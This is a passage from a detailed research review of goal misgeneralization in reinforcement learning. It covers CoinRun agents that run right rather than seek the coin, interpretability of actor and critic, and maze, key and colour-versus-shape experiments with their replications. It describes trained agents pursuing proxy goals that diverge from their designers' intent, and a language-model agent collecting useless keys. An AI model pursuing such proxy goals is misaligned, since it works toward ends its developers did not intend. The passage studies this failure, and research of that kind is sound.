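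Armstrong and colleagues also watched what the agent did, because the percentages couldn't settle the matter. In one level, it had run past the coin and was jumping up and down against the right-hand wall. It had nothing else left to do, but it didn't turn round. Its lack of memory can't explain this, because the coin was still visible on the screen.

The categories can overlap, as another of their levels shows. The standard agent stayed at the left and didn't approach a coin with monsters close by. Under the 2021 team's rules, this is a capability failure, because the agent reached neither the coin nor the end. But the agent was stuck partly because it had the wrong goal, which required it to get past the monsters and carry on. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that wanted the coin could have jumped straight to it before the monsters arrived, as Armstrong and colleagues' own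 agent did.

The phrase "ignores the coin" describes the agent's movement fairly but is misleading about how often it succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected the coin on most of the test levels, apparently almost always because the coin was on its way. When the coin was off its path, the agent didn't go back for it. Langosco and colleagues write in a caption that the agent "often skips the coin", which is a safer claim than their statement in the text that it generally ignores the coin "completely". Both baselines are also consistent with an attraction to the coin that is too weak to show in the videos. The team also looked for signs of such an attraction in the network itself, by testing what the actor and the critic respond to.

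## What the CoinRun network responds to

When the camp team started work, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already shown in detail which on-screen objects raise or lower the estimate of a CoinRun agent's critic. The coin was one that raised it. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that runs past coins, and the camp team used the same tools to investigate the discrepancy.

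### Splitting up the critic's estimate

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent for about two billion steps, ten times as many as the camp team used, and it failed about one level in 200. They also cut the network from twelve convolutional layers to five to make it easier to interpret. A convolutional layer scans the image with a set of small pattern detectors, called channels. In the smaller network, the detectors for whole objects ended up together in the third layer.

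Since the coin brings the only reward, the critic's estimate amounts to the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time. The method divides this number among the objects on the screen:

1. Run a frame through the network and record the activations $a$ of the third layer. Call the rest of the network $F$, so that the critic's estimate is $F(a)$.
2. Scale the activations up from zero to their real values, and add up how sensitive the estimate is to each of them along the way:

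   $$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

   where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.
3. Do this for a few thousand frames, then use non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns, to find the combinations of channels that matter most. These are the "features".
4. Name each feature by looking at the patches of screen that activate it most strongly.

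The second step, called integrated gradients, accounts for effects that have levelled off. A simpler method that measured the sensitivity only at the real activations would miss them. Suppose the estimate rises with an activation until the activation reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. At an activation of 1 the sensitivity is zero, so the simpler method would attribute nothing to the activation, although it produced the whole rise. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to it, and the attributions always add up to $F(a) - F(0)$.

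When Hilton and colleagues used four features, one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or an enemy moving right. Coins usually had a positive attribution and enemies a negative one. In one frame, the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin.

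The coin feature barely responded in the left half of the screen because coins never appeared there in training. The agent is always drawn in the centre, and the coin was always ahead of it. Armstrong and colleagues watched an agent jump at the right-hand wall with a coin still visible behind it. A convolutional detector might well pick up a coin on the left, but the later layers had not been trained to use that information, so the agent could have failed to turn round partly because it lacked the skill.

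### Removing a feature

To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If $v$ is the direction in activation space that corresponds to a feature, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. They built this into the next layer's weights, once for buzzsaws and once for enemies moving left, and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

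| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit caused the expected deaths and few others. Enemies can change direction, which probably explains the 0.97%. The edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent, though. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

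Neither edit involved the coin. Removing the coin feature could have given an early warning, because an agent that only needs to run right should finish ordinary levels just as often without it. The evidence showed that the feature responds to coins and raises the critic's estimate, but not that the actor heads for coins.

Hilton and colleagues did notice the underlying problem, in a discussion of why attributions sometimes have the wrong sign. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In symbols, let $c$ and $w$ be 1 when a coin or an end wall is in view and 0 otherwise, and write the estimate as

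$$V = V_0 + \beta_c\, c + \beta_w\, w$$

On training levels, $c$ and $w$ are almost always equal, so training determines only the sum $\beta_c + \beta_w$. A network with $\beta_c = 0$ and the same sum would predict rewards just as well. To estimate $\beta_c$ and $\beta_w$ separately, a researcher needs frames that show a coin without the wall or the wall without a coin.

### The same tools with the coin moved

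When jbkjr and Langosco of the camp team applied the 2020 tools to levels with randomly placed coins, the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. The published 2020 agent also ran past the coin, so the contrast doesn't come from comparing agents that behave differently.

They also extracted features from the new levels. On ordinary levels, one feature had clearly represented coins. In the new set, several features had many coins among their examples, sometimes alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins regardless of context. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

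Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the 2020 study, explained in the comments why the results on the new levels were hard to interpret. The team had used those levels both to choose the features and to measure their attribution, so the old coin feature might still have contributed, but too little to be chosen. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring their attribution on the new ones. A drop in the coin feature's attribution would still have two possible explanations: the feature might respond less to coins in unusual places, or it might respond as before while later layers used its output less. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

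He also warned against trusting the example patches too much, because they show only the strongest responses. In his study, every example for one feature contained a buzzsaw, yet the feature often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw.

The team got a clearer result when they set the features aside and plotted the critic's estimate over one complete run. The estimate may have responded a little to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. Adam Shimi liked the idea and asked whether they had tried it on more than one run.

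### Comparing 950 images

In a much larger comparison in the conference paper, Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without, and averaged the critic's output for each group. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

In the notation above, $\beta_w$ is large and $\beta_c$ is close to zero. The high output at a wall with no coin is an error, since there is no reward there to predict. The near-zero response to coins is a weaker finding, because an average can hide a small effect, or effects with opposite signs in different situations.

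Pixel-level maps provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Lee Sharkey computed how sensitive the critic's output was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws sometimes did too. The signs of the sensitivities were unreliable (a buzzsaw could appear beneficial), so the team used only their magnitudes. They concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

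These results show that a critic can predict rewards well on ordinary levels while hardly using the coin. They don't prove that the critic in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) ignored the coin, because they come from the team's own agent, which had a different architecture and much less training.

### Through the end wall

The actor could have learned the same proxy as the critic, which would make it head for the wall, or it could have learned simply to move right. Both produce the same behavior on normal levels because the wall stops the agent. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish the two.

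In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued right. If the cases are independent, this is good evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the true rate is above 97%. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin normally sits in training, and was lower once the agent had passed through. If the actor were pursuing what the critic rates most highly, it should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through it.

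The critic's proxy for the coin was the wall, and the actor's was moving right. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's proxy a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The actor and critic can disagree because the critic's estimates affect the actor only through training updates, not during play, and only for situations that come up in training. Moving right was a good choice nearly everywhere in CoinRun, and no training level had anything beyond the wall, so no update trained the actor to stop there.

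Further training on such levels might have brought the two into line. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9.9 just before the wall and 9.0 just after it. Passing through then produces a surprise of

$$\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 9.0 - 9.9 \approx -0.9$$

and PPO would make that move less likely. The agent would learn to stop at the wall, which is the critic's proxy and still not the coin. In the test, however, the network's weights were fixed.

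The test isn't perfect, because an agent beyond the wall sees a scene that never occurred in training, with the wall behind it. An agent attracted to left-facing walls might not recognize one from the other side. But it would still have had to pass through the wall to get there, and "move right" explains all 114 cases more simply.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. Correcting the critic's estimates would therefore not repair the agent unless further training passed the correction on to the actor.

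Later work on Procgen suggests why the actor and critic might learn different things. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share most of a network with agents that have a separate network for each. With separate networks, the actor's internal representation contained 20% less information about the current training level than the shared representation did, and the critic's contained 35% more. The actor's also contained more information about the agent's previous action, and the critic's contained less. These results are consistent with a critic that relies on a landmark and an actor that relies on a direction. But the camp team's actor and critic shared a convolutional network and separated only near the output, so the comparison is only suggestive.

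Sharkey devised and ran both the critic comparison and the wall test, with help from Langosco. Both used an existing agent, so neither required another training run of about 30 GPU-hours. They also needed a small change to the game and a guess about which features to separate.

### A simulator in place of the game

Sharkey's own camp team, which built the imitation of CoinRun, was studying the game's agents more generally. Sharkey already had a $44,668 grant for research on monitoring and analysing artificial agents, listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) grants. The slides for the team's final presentation, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization* (Chiswick, Braun and colleagues), also list Koch and Langosco, so the two projects overlapped.

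The team needed the imitation because some of the causes of an agent's behaviour lie outside its network. For example, when an agent presses a light switch, its visual neurons respond to the light, but no connection inside the network leads from the pressing to the seeing. CoinRun's program doesn't provide gradients (the sensitivity of one quantity to another), so the team couldn't use them to trace causes through the game itself.

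The imitation of the game was part of a variational autoencoder, a network that learned to compress sequences of play into a short list of numbers and rebuild them from it. The half that rebuilt them contained the trained agent, with its weights fixed, and an LSTM, a type of network with memory, that learned to produce the next screen in response to the agent's actions. This let gradients flow through both the agent and the simulated game. By adjusting the list of numbers, the team could generate sequences in which the critic's estimate was high, low or rising, or in which the agent took a chosen series of actions.

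The team could also look for whatever most activated a single neuron in the agent's memory, which the agents in the coin experiment lacked. The results were hard to interpret because individual neurons responded to different things in different contexts. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity and have found it in animals performing tasks. According to AI Safety Camp's summary, the team therefore studied directions instead, which are patterns of activity across many neurons.

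*Saliency as causality*, a longer online write-up marked as an unfinished draft, describes an intervention much like the 2020 edits. Whenever the agent's memory moved in the direction associated with buzzsaws, the researchers substituted the direction for boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. The draft has a placeholder where the percentages should be, so the size of the effect is unknown.

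The simulator was also crude. The team had to switch off the game's background images, and the simulated game sometimes continued after the agent reached the coin. The simulated agent always took its most probable action, which left out rarer behaviour. CaveFlyer, a more complex Procgen game, seemed too complex for a simulator of that size.

A better simulator would not by itself have exposed the coin problem. If it learns from recordings of ordinary levels, it will tend to generate coins beside end walls. A search for sequences that get high values from the critic would then produce both together, and a researcher could easily attribute the high values to the coin.

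### Readable features and unreadable goals

On ordinary levels, the 2020 agent's coin feature responded to coins, and coins raised the critic's estimate. Someone who studied the agent only on those levels could reasonably have concluded that it was trying to get coins. Inferring that goal would be a mistake, because on those levels the same facts also fit an agent that follows the wall or just runs right.

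Hilton and colleagues proposed that a network develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training is varied enough at that level. This hypothesis helps explain why the features could be so clear while the goal was not. To test it, two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of game levels. They judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable with 100 training levels, depending on the rater and the network, and between 70% and 96% with 100,000. Hilton and colleagues still considered the hypothesis "highly unproven", partly because the ratings were subjective.

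CoinRun varies where objects are, so on this view its agents should develop good object detectors, and they did. It never varies the relation between the coin and the end of the level, so training doesn't require the network to value the two separately. More ordinary levels would make the features clearer but wouldn't settle which of the two the network values.

Researchers have continued to use CoinRun for this kind of work. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what CoinRun agents trained with five methods attend to and how their networks represent the game. Such comparisons can show how training methods differ, but distinguishing an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the wall would require levels where the coin is away from the wall.

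If people can read a policy in full, they may not need that test to find a problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for training decision-tree agents, which choose each action by following a series of yes-or-no questions. One such agent learned to cross a small grid with lava in it. Its rules were enough for that one layout, but reading them showed that it hadn't learned the general task of reaching the goal. The agent then got stuck in tests with the goal and lava moved, which confirmed this. The thesis presents the case as goal misgeneralization, although getting stuck would count as a capability failure in the CoinRun experiment. A single fixed grid also needs far fewer rules than CoinRun, where the agent works from raw pixels on levels it has never seen.

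## Mazes, coloured objects and keys: the companion experiments and their replications

Langosco and colleagues looked for goal misgeneralization in four games: CoinRun and three mazes. Each maze separates the reward from a different kind of proxy: a place, a tool, or one aspect of the goal's appearance. The first two maze designs came from the 2019 proposals. In the third maze, an agent chose colour over shape, but two later studies make a general preference for colour seem much less likely.

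### Cheese in the corner

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese placed at random. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze, then tested the agent with the cheese placed at random again. It ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

They call this a location proxy, as opposed to the CoinRun actor's directional proxy ("move right"). In 2021 the team still grouped the two together as simple patterns of action, and Adam Shimi objected that getting to the corner of a maze seems much more complicated than always moving right. He had a point, because the game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves no loops. Exactly one route connects any two squares, and it may lead down or left before it leads up, so an agent that only pressed "up" and "right" would soon be stuck.

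The single route also makes lucky successes easier to interpret than in CoinRun, where an agent that isn't pursuing the coin still hits it on many levels. A mouse heading for the corner touches the cheese only if the cheese lies on that route.

David Krueger suggested a further test, and Langosco ran it. He trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, rather than always in the corner itself, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, which the team found somewhat surprising.

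This result looks odd next to the CoinRun result, where misplacing the coin on 2% of training levels made a big difference. The reason is probably that the misplaced coins could be anywhere in the level, while the cheese was always near the corner. An agent that goes to the top right and then searches nearby for cheese earns full reward on every such training level. Moving the cheese a little trains the agent not to stop at the exact corner, but doesn't train it to search the rest of the maze.

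The basic result also holds outside Procgen. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test in a simpler grid world, with the cheese usually in the top left corner, and standard training again produced agents that misgeneralized. They also proved a condition under which this can happen. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of training levels on which the two goals call for different behaviour, then an agent that always pursues the corner loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. If training may stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, it can stop at that agent when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't show how likely this outcome is, because it includes no model of what networks find easy to learn.

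### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues also turned Barnett's keys and chests into a maze test, adapted from the Procgen game Heist. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

The proxy here is an instrumental goal, useful only as a means to the reward. Unlike the corner and the end wall, it never matched the reward perfectly, even in training, because a key leads to reward only when the agent reaches a chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they give more frequent feedback than opened chests do.

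The habit greatly reduces the agent's reward only if the agent leaves chests unopened. With the discount of 0.999 per step, a chest opened 50 steps late still gives about 95% of its reward ($0.999^{50} \approx 0.951$), so an agent that gathered every key and then opened every chest would lose very little. The team's training chart does show a much lower reward on the test mazes than on the training mazes, but the raw totals are comparable only if both kinds of maze allow the same number of openings.

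The top right of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these, leaving the remaining chests shut. This was its strangest behaviour, and it is the best evidence that the agent was drawn to keys themselves, because an agent that wanted keys only to open chests would have no reason to chase keys it already had. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent had probably used most keys soon after finding them and would rarely have seen a full inventory.

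Abdel Sadek and colleagues also reproduced this failure. They trained mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests and tested on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where seven of the keys are useless.

Language models show a weaker form of the same habit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that needed a key to unlock a door picked it up and reached the goal every time. When the key served no purpose, the agent still picked it up in 17% of its runs. The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of its assigned task. The cause would then differ from the one in Barnett's maze, because nobody had trained this agent on mazes where keys were scarce. The 17% is weaker evidence of a habit if the key often lay on the agent's route.

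### The yellow gem and the red line

In the corner and CoinRun tests, the agent could have learned to seek either a position or an object. In the remaining test, Langosco and colleagues compared two visual cues, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, so it could not rely on the line's position. Then they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which the only route to the gem ran through the red line. In the 2021 version, the training object was a yellow gem, and the agent preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

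Langosco and colleagues call this "observation ambiguity", meaning that several features identify the goal during training but belong to different objects in the test. The agent's choice is goal misgeneralization if its designer wanted lines, but correct if the designer wanted yellow things.

With 102 trials, the 89% has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. A more serious doubt is whether the agent could see the objects clearly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, started from the original code and noticed that objects were disappearing when the game shrank its 512 by 512 pixel image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, each square ends up only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When either remained,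 it was only one to four coloured pixels, too few to show much shape.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the damage. Suppose the agent always takes the gem when the line is invisible, which is half of the time, and takes it with probability $q$ otherwise. Then

$$0.5 + 0.5\,q = 0.89, \qquad q = 0.78$$

Under these assumptions, which ignore the invisible gems, the preference for the gem remains but is weaker. The original artwork also had small errors: the red line had a few yellow pixels, and the gem was a different shade of yellow from the yellow line.

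### Three colour channels

Ramanauskas and Şimşek, both at the University of Bath, then built a cleaner version. They used only 5 by 5 mazes, redrew the objects in pure colours, and removed the dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 GPU-minutes instead of 40 GPU-hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents using about as much compute as 17 training runs of the original experiment. They tested the agents on over 10 million episodes.

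They measured each agent's competence by its average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and one that moved at random took 96. They also measured how often each agent reached a given object first. As in CoinRun, they needed a baseline for how often this happened by accident, so they made one of the objects invisible. Agents stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the other one, so reaching an object first on 80% of levels already counts as a full preference for it.

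The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in 2022, though several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The change should not have affected the choice of an agent that simply valued colour over shape, because neither line was yellow.

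The explanation lies in how computers store images. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking at the red grid alone, or at the green grid alone, and training rewards either equally. On a black background, this is what the test objects look like to each kind of agent:

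| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible, and the line looks just as it did in training | Only the gem is visible |
| Green | Only the gem is visible | Both visible, and the line looks just as it did in training |

An agent that relies on the green channel chooses the gem over the red line because it can't see the line, and an observer concludes that it prefers colour. If the line is green, the same agent will appear to prefer shape.

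This also helps explain the first 100 agents' behaviour. The maze's background textures are spread unevenly across the three channels, so one channel may have been more useful than another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the background black and trained 100 new agents, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. The new agents split about evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one, and many showed no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

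If the channel explains the choices, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape.

Another result is more direct evidence against the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line on a black background, where only the red channel is useful, then offered them a yellow line or a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training object in the red channel, so if the explanation were right, all of the agents should have chosen it. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers write that they don't know why. The extra green in the yellow line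 may have led some agents to avoid it. The same agents seemed to avoid pure green and pure blue lines in other tests, perhaps because they mistook them for walls.

### One agent in 512

Retraining with a new seed was enough to change which object an agent pursued, without affecting how well it navigated the maze. To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on black, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random play when both lines were in single-channel colours, and strongly preferred purple lines.

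With 22 measurements on each of 512 agents, some agents are bound to look unusual by chance, and the researchers dismiss one they found, with slightly circular preferences, as almost surely a statistical artefact. Strong preferences measured over 1,000 levels are harder to explain by chance. But one case in 512 gives only a rough idea of how common such agents are, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

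### Agents with known histories

The 2023 study did not control which channel agents came to rely on and only observed the result. In 2026, Jason Brown and Edward Young at Cambridge tried to predict an agent's preferences from what it had been trained on. Their study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also added a second stage of training, because developers train current AI systems in several stages and know little about how the earlier stages affect final behaviour.

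The mazes are 8 by 8, and every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, with a limit of 200 steps. There are 12 goal objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red, blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus, ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained on sequences in which some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing, bringing the total to 298.

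For the tests, the researchers added green and two new shapes, none of which had ever been a goal, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, about 8.2 million episodes across all agents, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They first checked whether an agent's choices were consistent with one another. Suppose it prefers a red cross to a blue plus and a blue plus to a black ring. If each object has a fixed value for the agent, it should prefer the red cross to the black ring by a margin that follows from the other two. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$, as in the Elo ratings of chess players, with

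$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest. With near-ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure measures how coherent each agent's preferences are. It doesn't show whether those preferences can be predicted from the agent's training, because the scores come from the agent's own choices.

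In the scores averaged over all agents with one stage of training, shape affected preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls are also black. But individual agents varied. One trained on a red cross preferred crosses much more strongly than red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only slightly preferred diamonds.

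Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For an agent first trained on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly increased its preference for red, and it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

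### Latent policy gradients

To predict such effects, Brown and Young use a method they call latent policy gradients. They replace the agent, a network of 4.8 million parameters, with a model that has ten adjustable numbers, and simulate how training would change those numbers.

The ten numbers form a list $w$, the latent variables. An object is a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one per colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and 0 elsewhere. A table of numbers $S$, the saliency matrix, describes how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The value of an object to the simulated agent is $v = \phi \cdot S w$, and the probability that it goes to the object when nothing else is on offer is

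$$\Pi = \frac{e^{v}}{1 + e^{v}}$$

For a stage of training on one goal, the method adjusts $w$ to increase

$$J = \Pi + \tau\, h(\Pi), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, entropy, is largest when the outcome is a toss-up, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The constant $\tau$ sets how strong this effect is. Each update adds the gradient of $J$ to $w$:

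$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,\Pi\,(1 - \Pi)\, S^{\top}\phi$$

The updates stop changing $w$ when $v = 1/\tau$. A second stage of training starts from the $w$ that the first stage left behind.

The values that Brown and Young fitted to their data are enough to work through an update for a red cross:

1. They obtained $\tau = 0.698$, and every entry of $w$ starts at −0.372. This gives the red cross a value of $v = -1.38$, and the simulated agent goes to it with probability 0.20.
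2. The factor in front of $S^{\top}\phi$ is $(1 + 0.698 \times 1.38) \times 0.20 \times 0.80 \approx 0.315$.
3. Adding $0.315\, S^{\top}\phi$ to $w$ raises the value of the red cross by $0.315 \times \lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2 = 0.315 \times 12.57 \approx 3.96$. It is now 2.58, and the probability is 0.93.
4. That is too high, since $1/\tau = 1.43$. The next updates bring the value back down, and it settles at 1.43, a probability of 0.81.

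The same updates change the values of objects that the simulated agent has never met. A blue cross ends up at about 0.57 and a red diamond at about −0.94. When offered both, the agent should go to the blue cross 56% of the time, the red diamond 12% of the time, and neither the rest of the time. Shape outweighs colour here because the cross has a fitted strength of 8.9 and red only 4.5. But the diamond's strength is only 3.5, less than red's, which fits the agent that was trained on a red diamond and came to prefer red.

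The arithmetic also shows why a shared feature interferes with learning a new one. Training on a red diamond raises the value of a red cross from −1.38 to about −0.04, purely because both are red. A second stage of training on the red cross then needs to add only 1.47, instead of 2.82, to reach 1.43, so the agent learns roughly half as much from the second stage.

The table $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value make 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young fitted them by minimizing the mismatch between predicted and observed choices (the KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction), and compared the method with cruder ones:

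| Method | Mismatch, all agents | Mismatch on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, with both stages simulated at once | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, with only the last stage simulated | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions clearly worse, which confirms that early goals matter. Ignoring the order of the stages makes little difference in the first column. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. No method that adds separate values for colour and shape could get the mismatch for all agents below 0.125, even if fitted to each agent individually. The 57 shared numbers therefore achieve about 89% of the possible improvement over equal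 chances.

Latent policy gradients correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% after the researchers removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest. Both figures come from the agents they had used for fitting. Overfitting is a minor concern, however, because the mismatch rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 when they held out a quarter of the training sequences.

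### Why colour won in 2022 and shape in 2026

Brown and Young say shape had a strong influence because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, tend to favour it, as earlier research on image classification had found. This can't fully explain the result, because the 2022 agent also had a convolutional network. The two networks had different designs, but nearly everything else about the experiments differed too.

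The 2022 agent often couldn't see the red line at all, and when it could, the line was only a few pixels. An agent can generalize by shape only if the shape is visible in its input. In the 2026 mazes each square is 16 by 16 pixels, which is enough to make a cross recognizable.

The choice of colours also matters. Yellow uses the red and green channels, but the red line used only the red one, so an agent that relied on the green channel could not see it. In 2026 the red, blue and green objects each used a single channel, which could even have favoured shape. If the floor of those mazes is white, a red cross and a blue cross look like the same dark cross in the green channel, and an agent that learned to use that channel would treat them alike.

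The 2022 figure comes from one training object and one pair of test objects. The 2026 result averages over 12 training objects and hundreds of pairs, and it includes an agent that preferred colour. If Langosco and colleagues had trained on a large red cross, they might well have reported a preference for shape. The two findings don't contradict each other, and neither supports a general rule about what reinforcement learning agents prefer.

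### What one trained agent can establish

One agent is enough to show that training with a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Testing that agent on more levels measures its behaviour more precisely but doesn't help predict what the next training run will produce. The 2023 results show that a new seed can lead to different behaviour.

Judging how typical a failure is depends on the number of training runs. The CoinRun team saw consistent behaviour across ten seeds. If a quarter of all training runs produced an agent that went for the coin, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no such agent in ten runs. The ten runs therefore show that the failure is typical of that set-up, but they can't rule out a sizeable minority of exceptions.

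Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that their many overlapping training sequences serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds. This is reasonable for averages, because the other agents dilute a fluke in any one of them. It is less so for individual cases such as the red diamond agent, whose preference for red might not reappear if it were retrained with another seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise warn that an explanation of how a network produces its behaviour may be true of one checkpoint but not of the same model retrained with a different seed.

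## DeepMind's replication and the tree gridworld as a course exercise

Training more agents on the same set-up shows how typical a failure is there, but testing whether the set-up causes the failure requires a different network and training algorithm. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, DeepMind researchers repeated the CoinRun experiment with both changed, about three months after the camp team presented its paper at ICML. They also looked for the same failure in very different systems. One of their examples, a small game about chopping trees, later became a beginner's course project.

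### How far the coin has to move

DeepMind varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, whereas the camp team had varied how often it was out of place. The researchers set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length and dropped it until it landed on something solid. With a range starting at 80%, for example, the coin could be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, with equal probability. They trained agents on several ranges and tested them on narrower and wider ones, averaging the results over ten seeds.

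Agents trained with the coin only at the end ran to the end, as before. The researchers then ran the same agents again with the coin invisible, as in the camp team's baseline. The average reward hardly changed, which suggests that the agents had been collecting coins by accident.

Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. This is surprising after the cheese experiment, where agents kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. It also counts against the obvious explanation for the difference between the two games, which is that the camp team's misplaced coins worked because they could be anywhere. CoinRun's moving view may matter more, though this is a guess. The screen follows the character, so when the end wall is out of view, a coin near the end looks much like one halfway along. A maze agent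 always sees the whole maze, including the corner. This would explain why a little variety helps so much more in CoinRun than in the maze.

The replication also rules out some explanations for the original failure. DeepMind trained with V-MPO instead of PPO and used about 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. Its network included an LSTM, so unlike the camp team's agent, it could in principle remember a coin that had left the screen, though it had little reason to learn to because no training level required going back for one. DeepMind used 1,024 processes playing the game for each learner, plus two V100 GPUs, which is well beyond the hardware for a student project.

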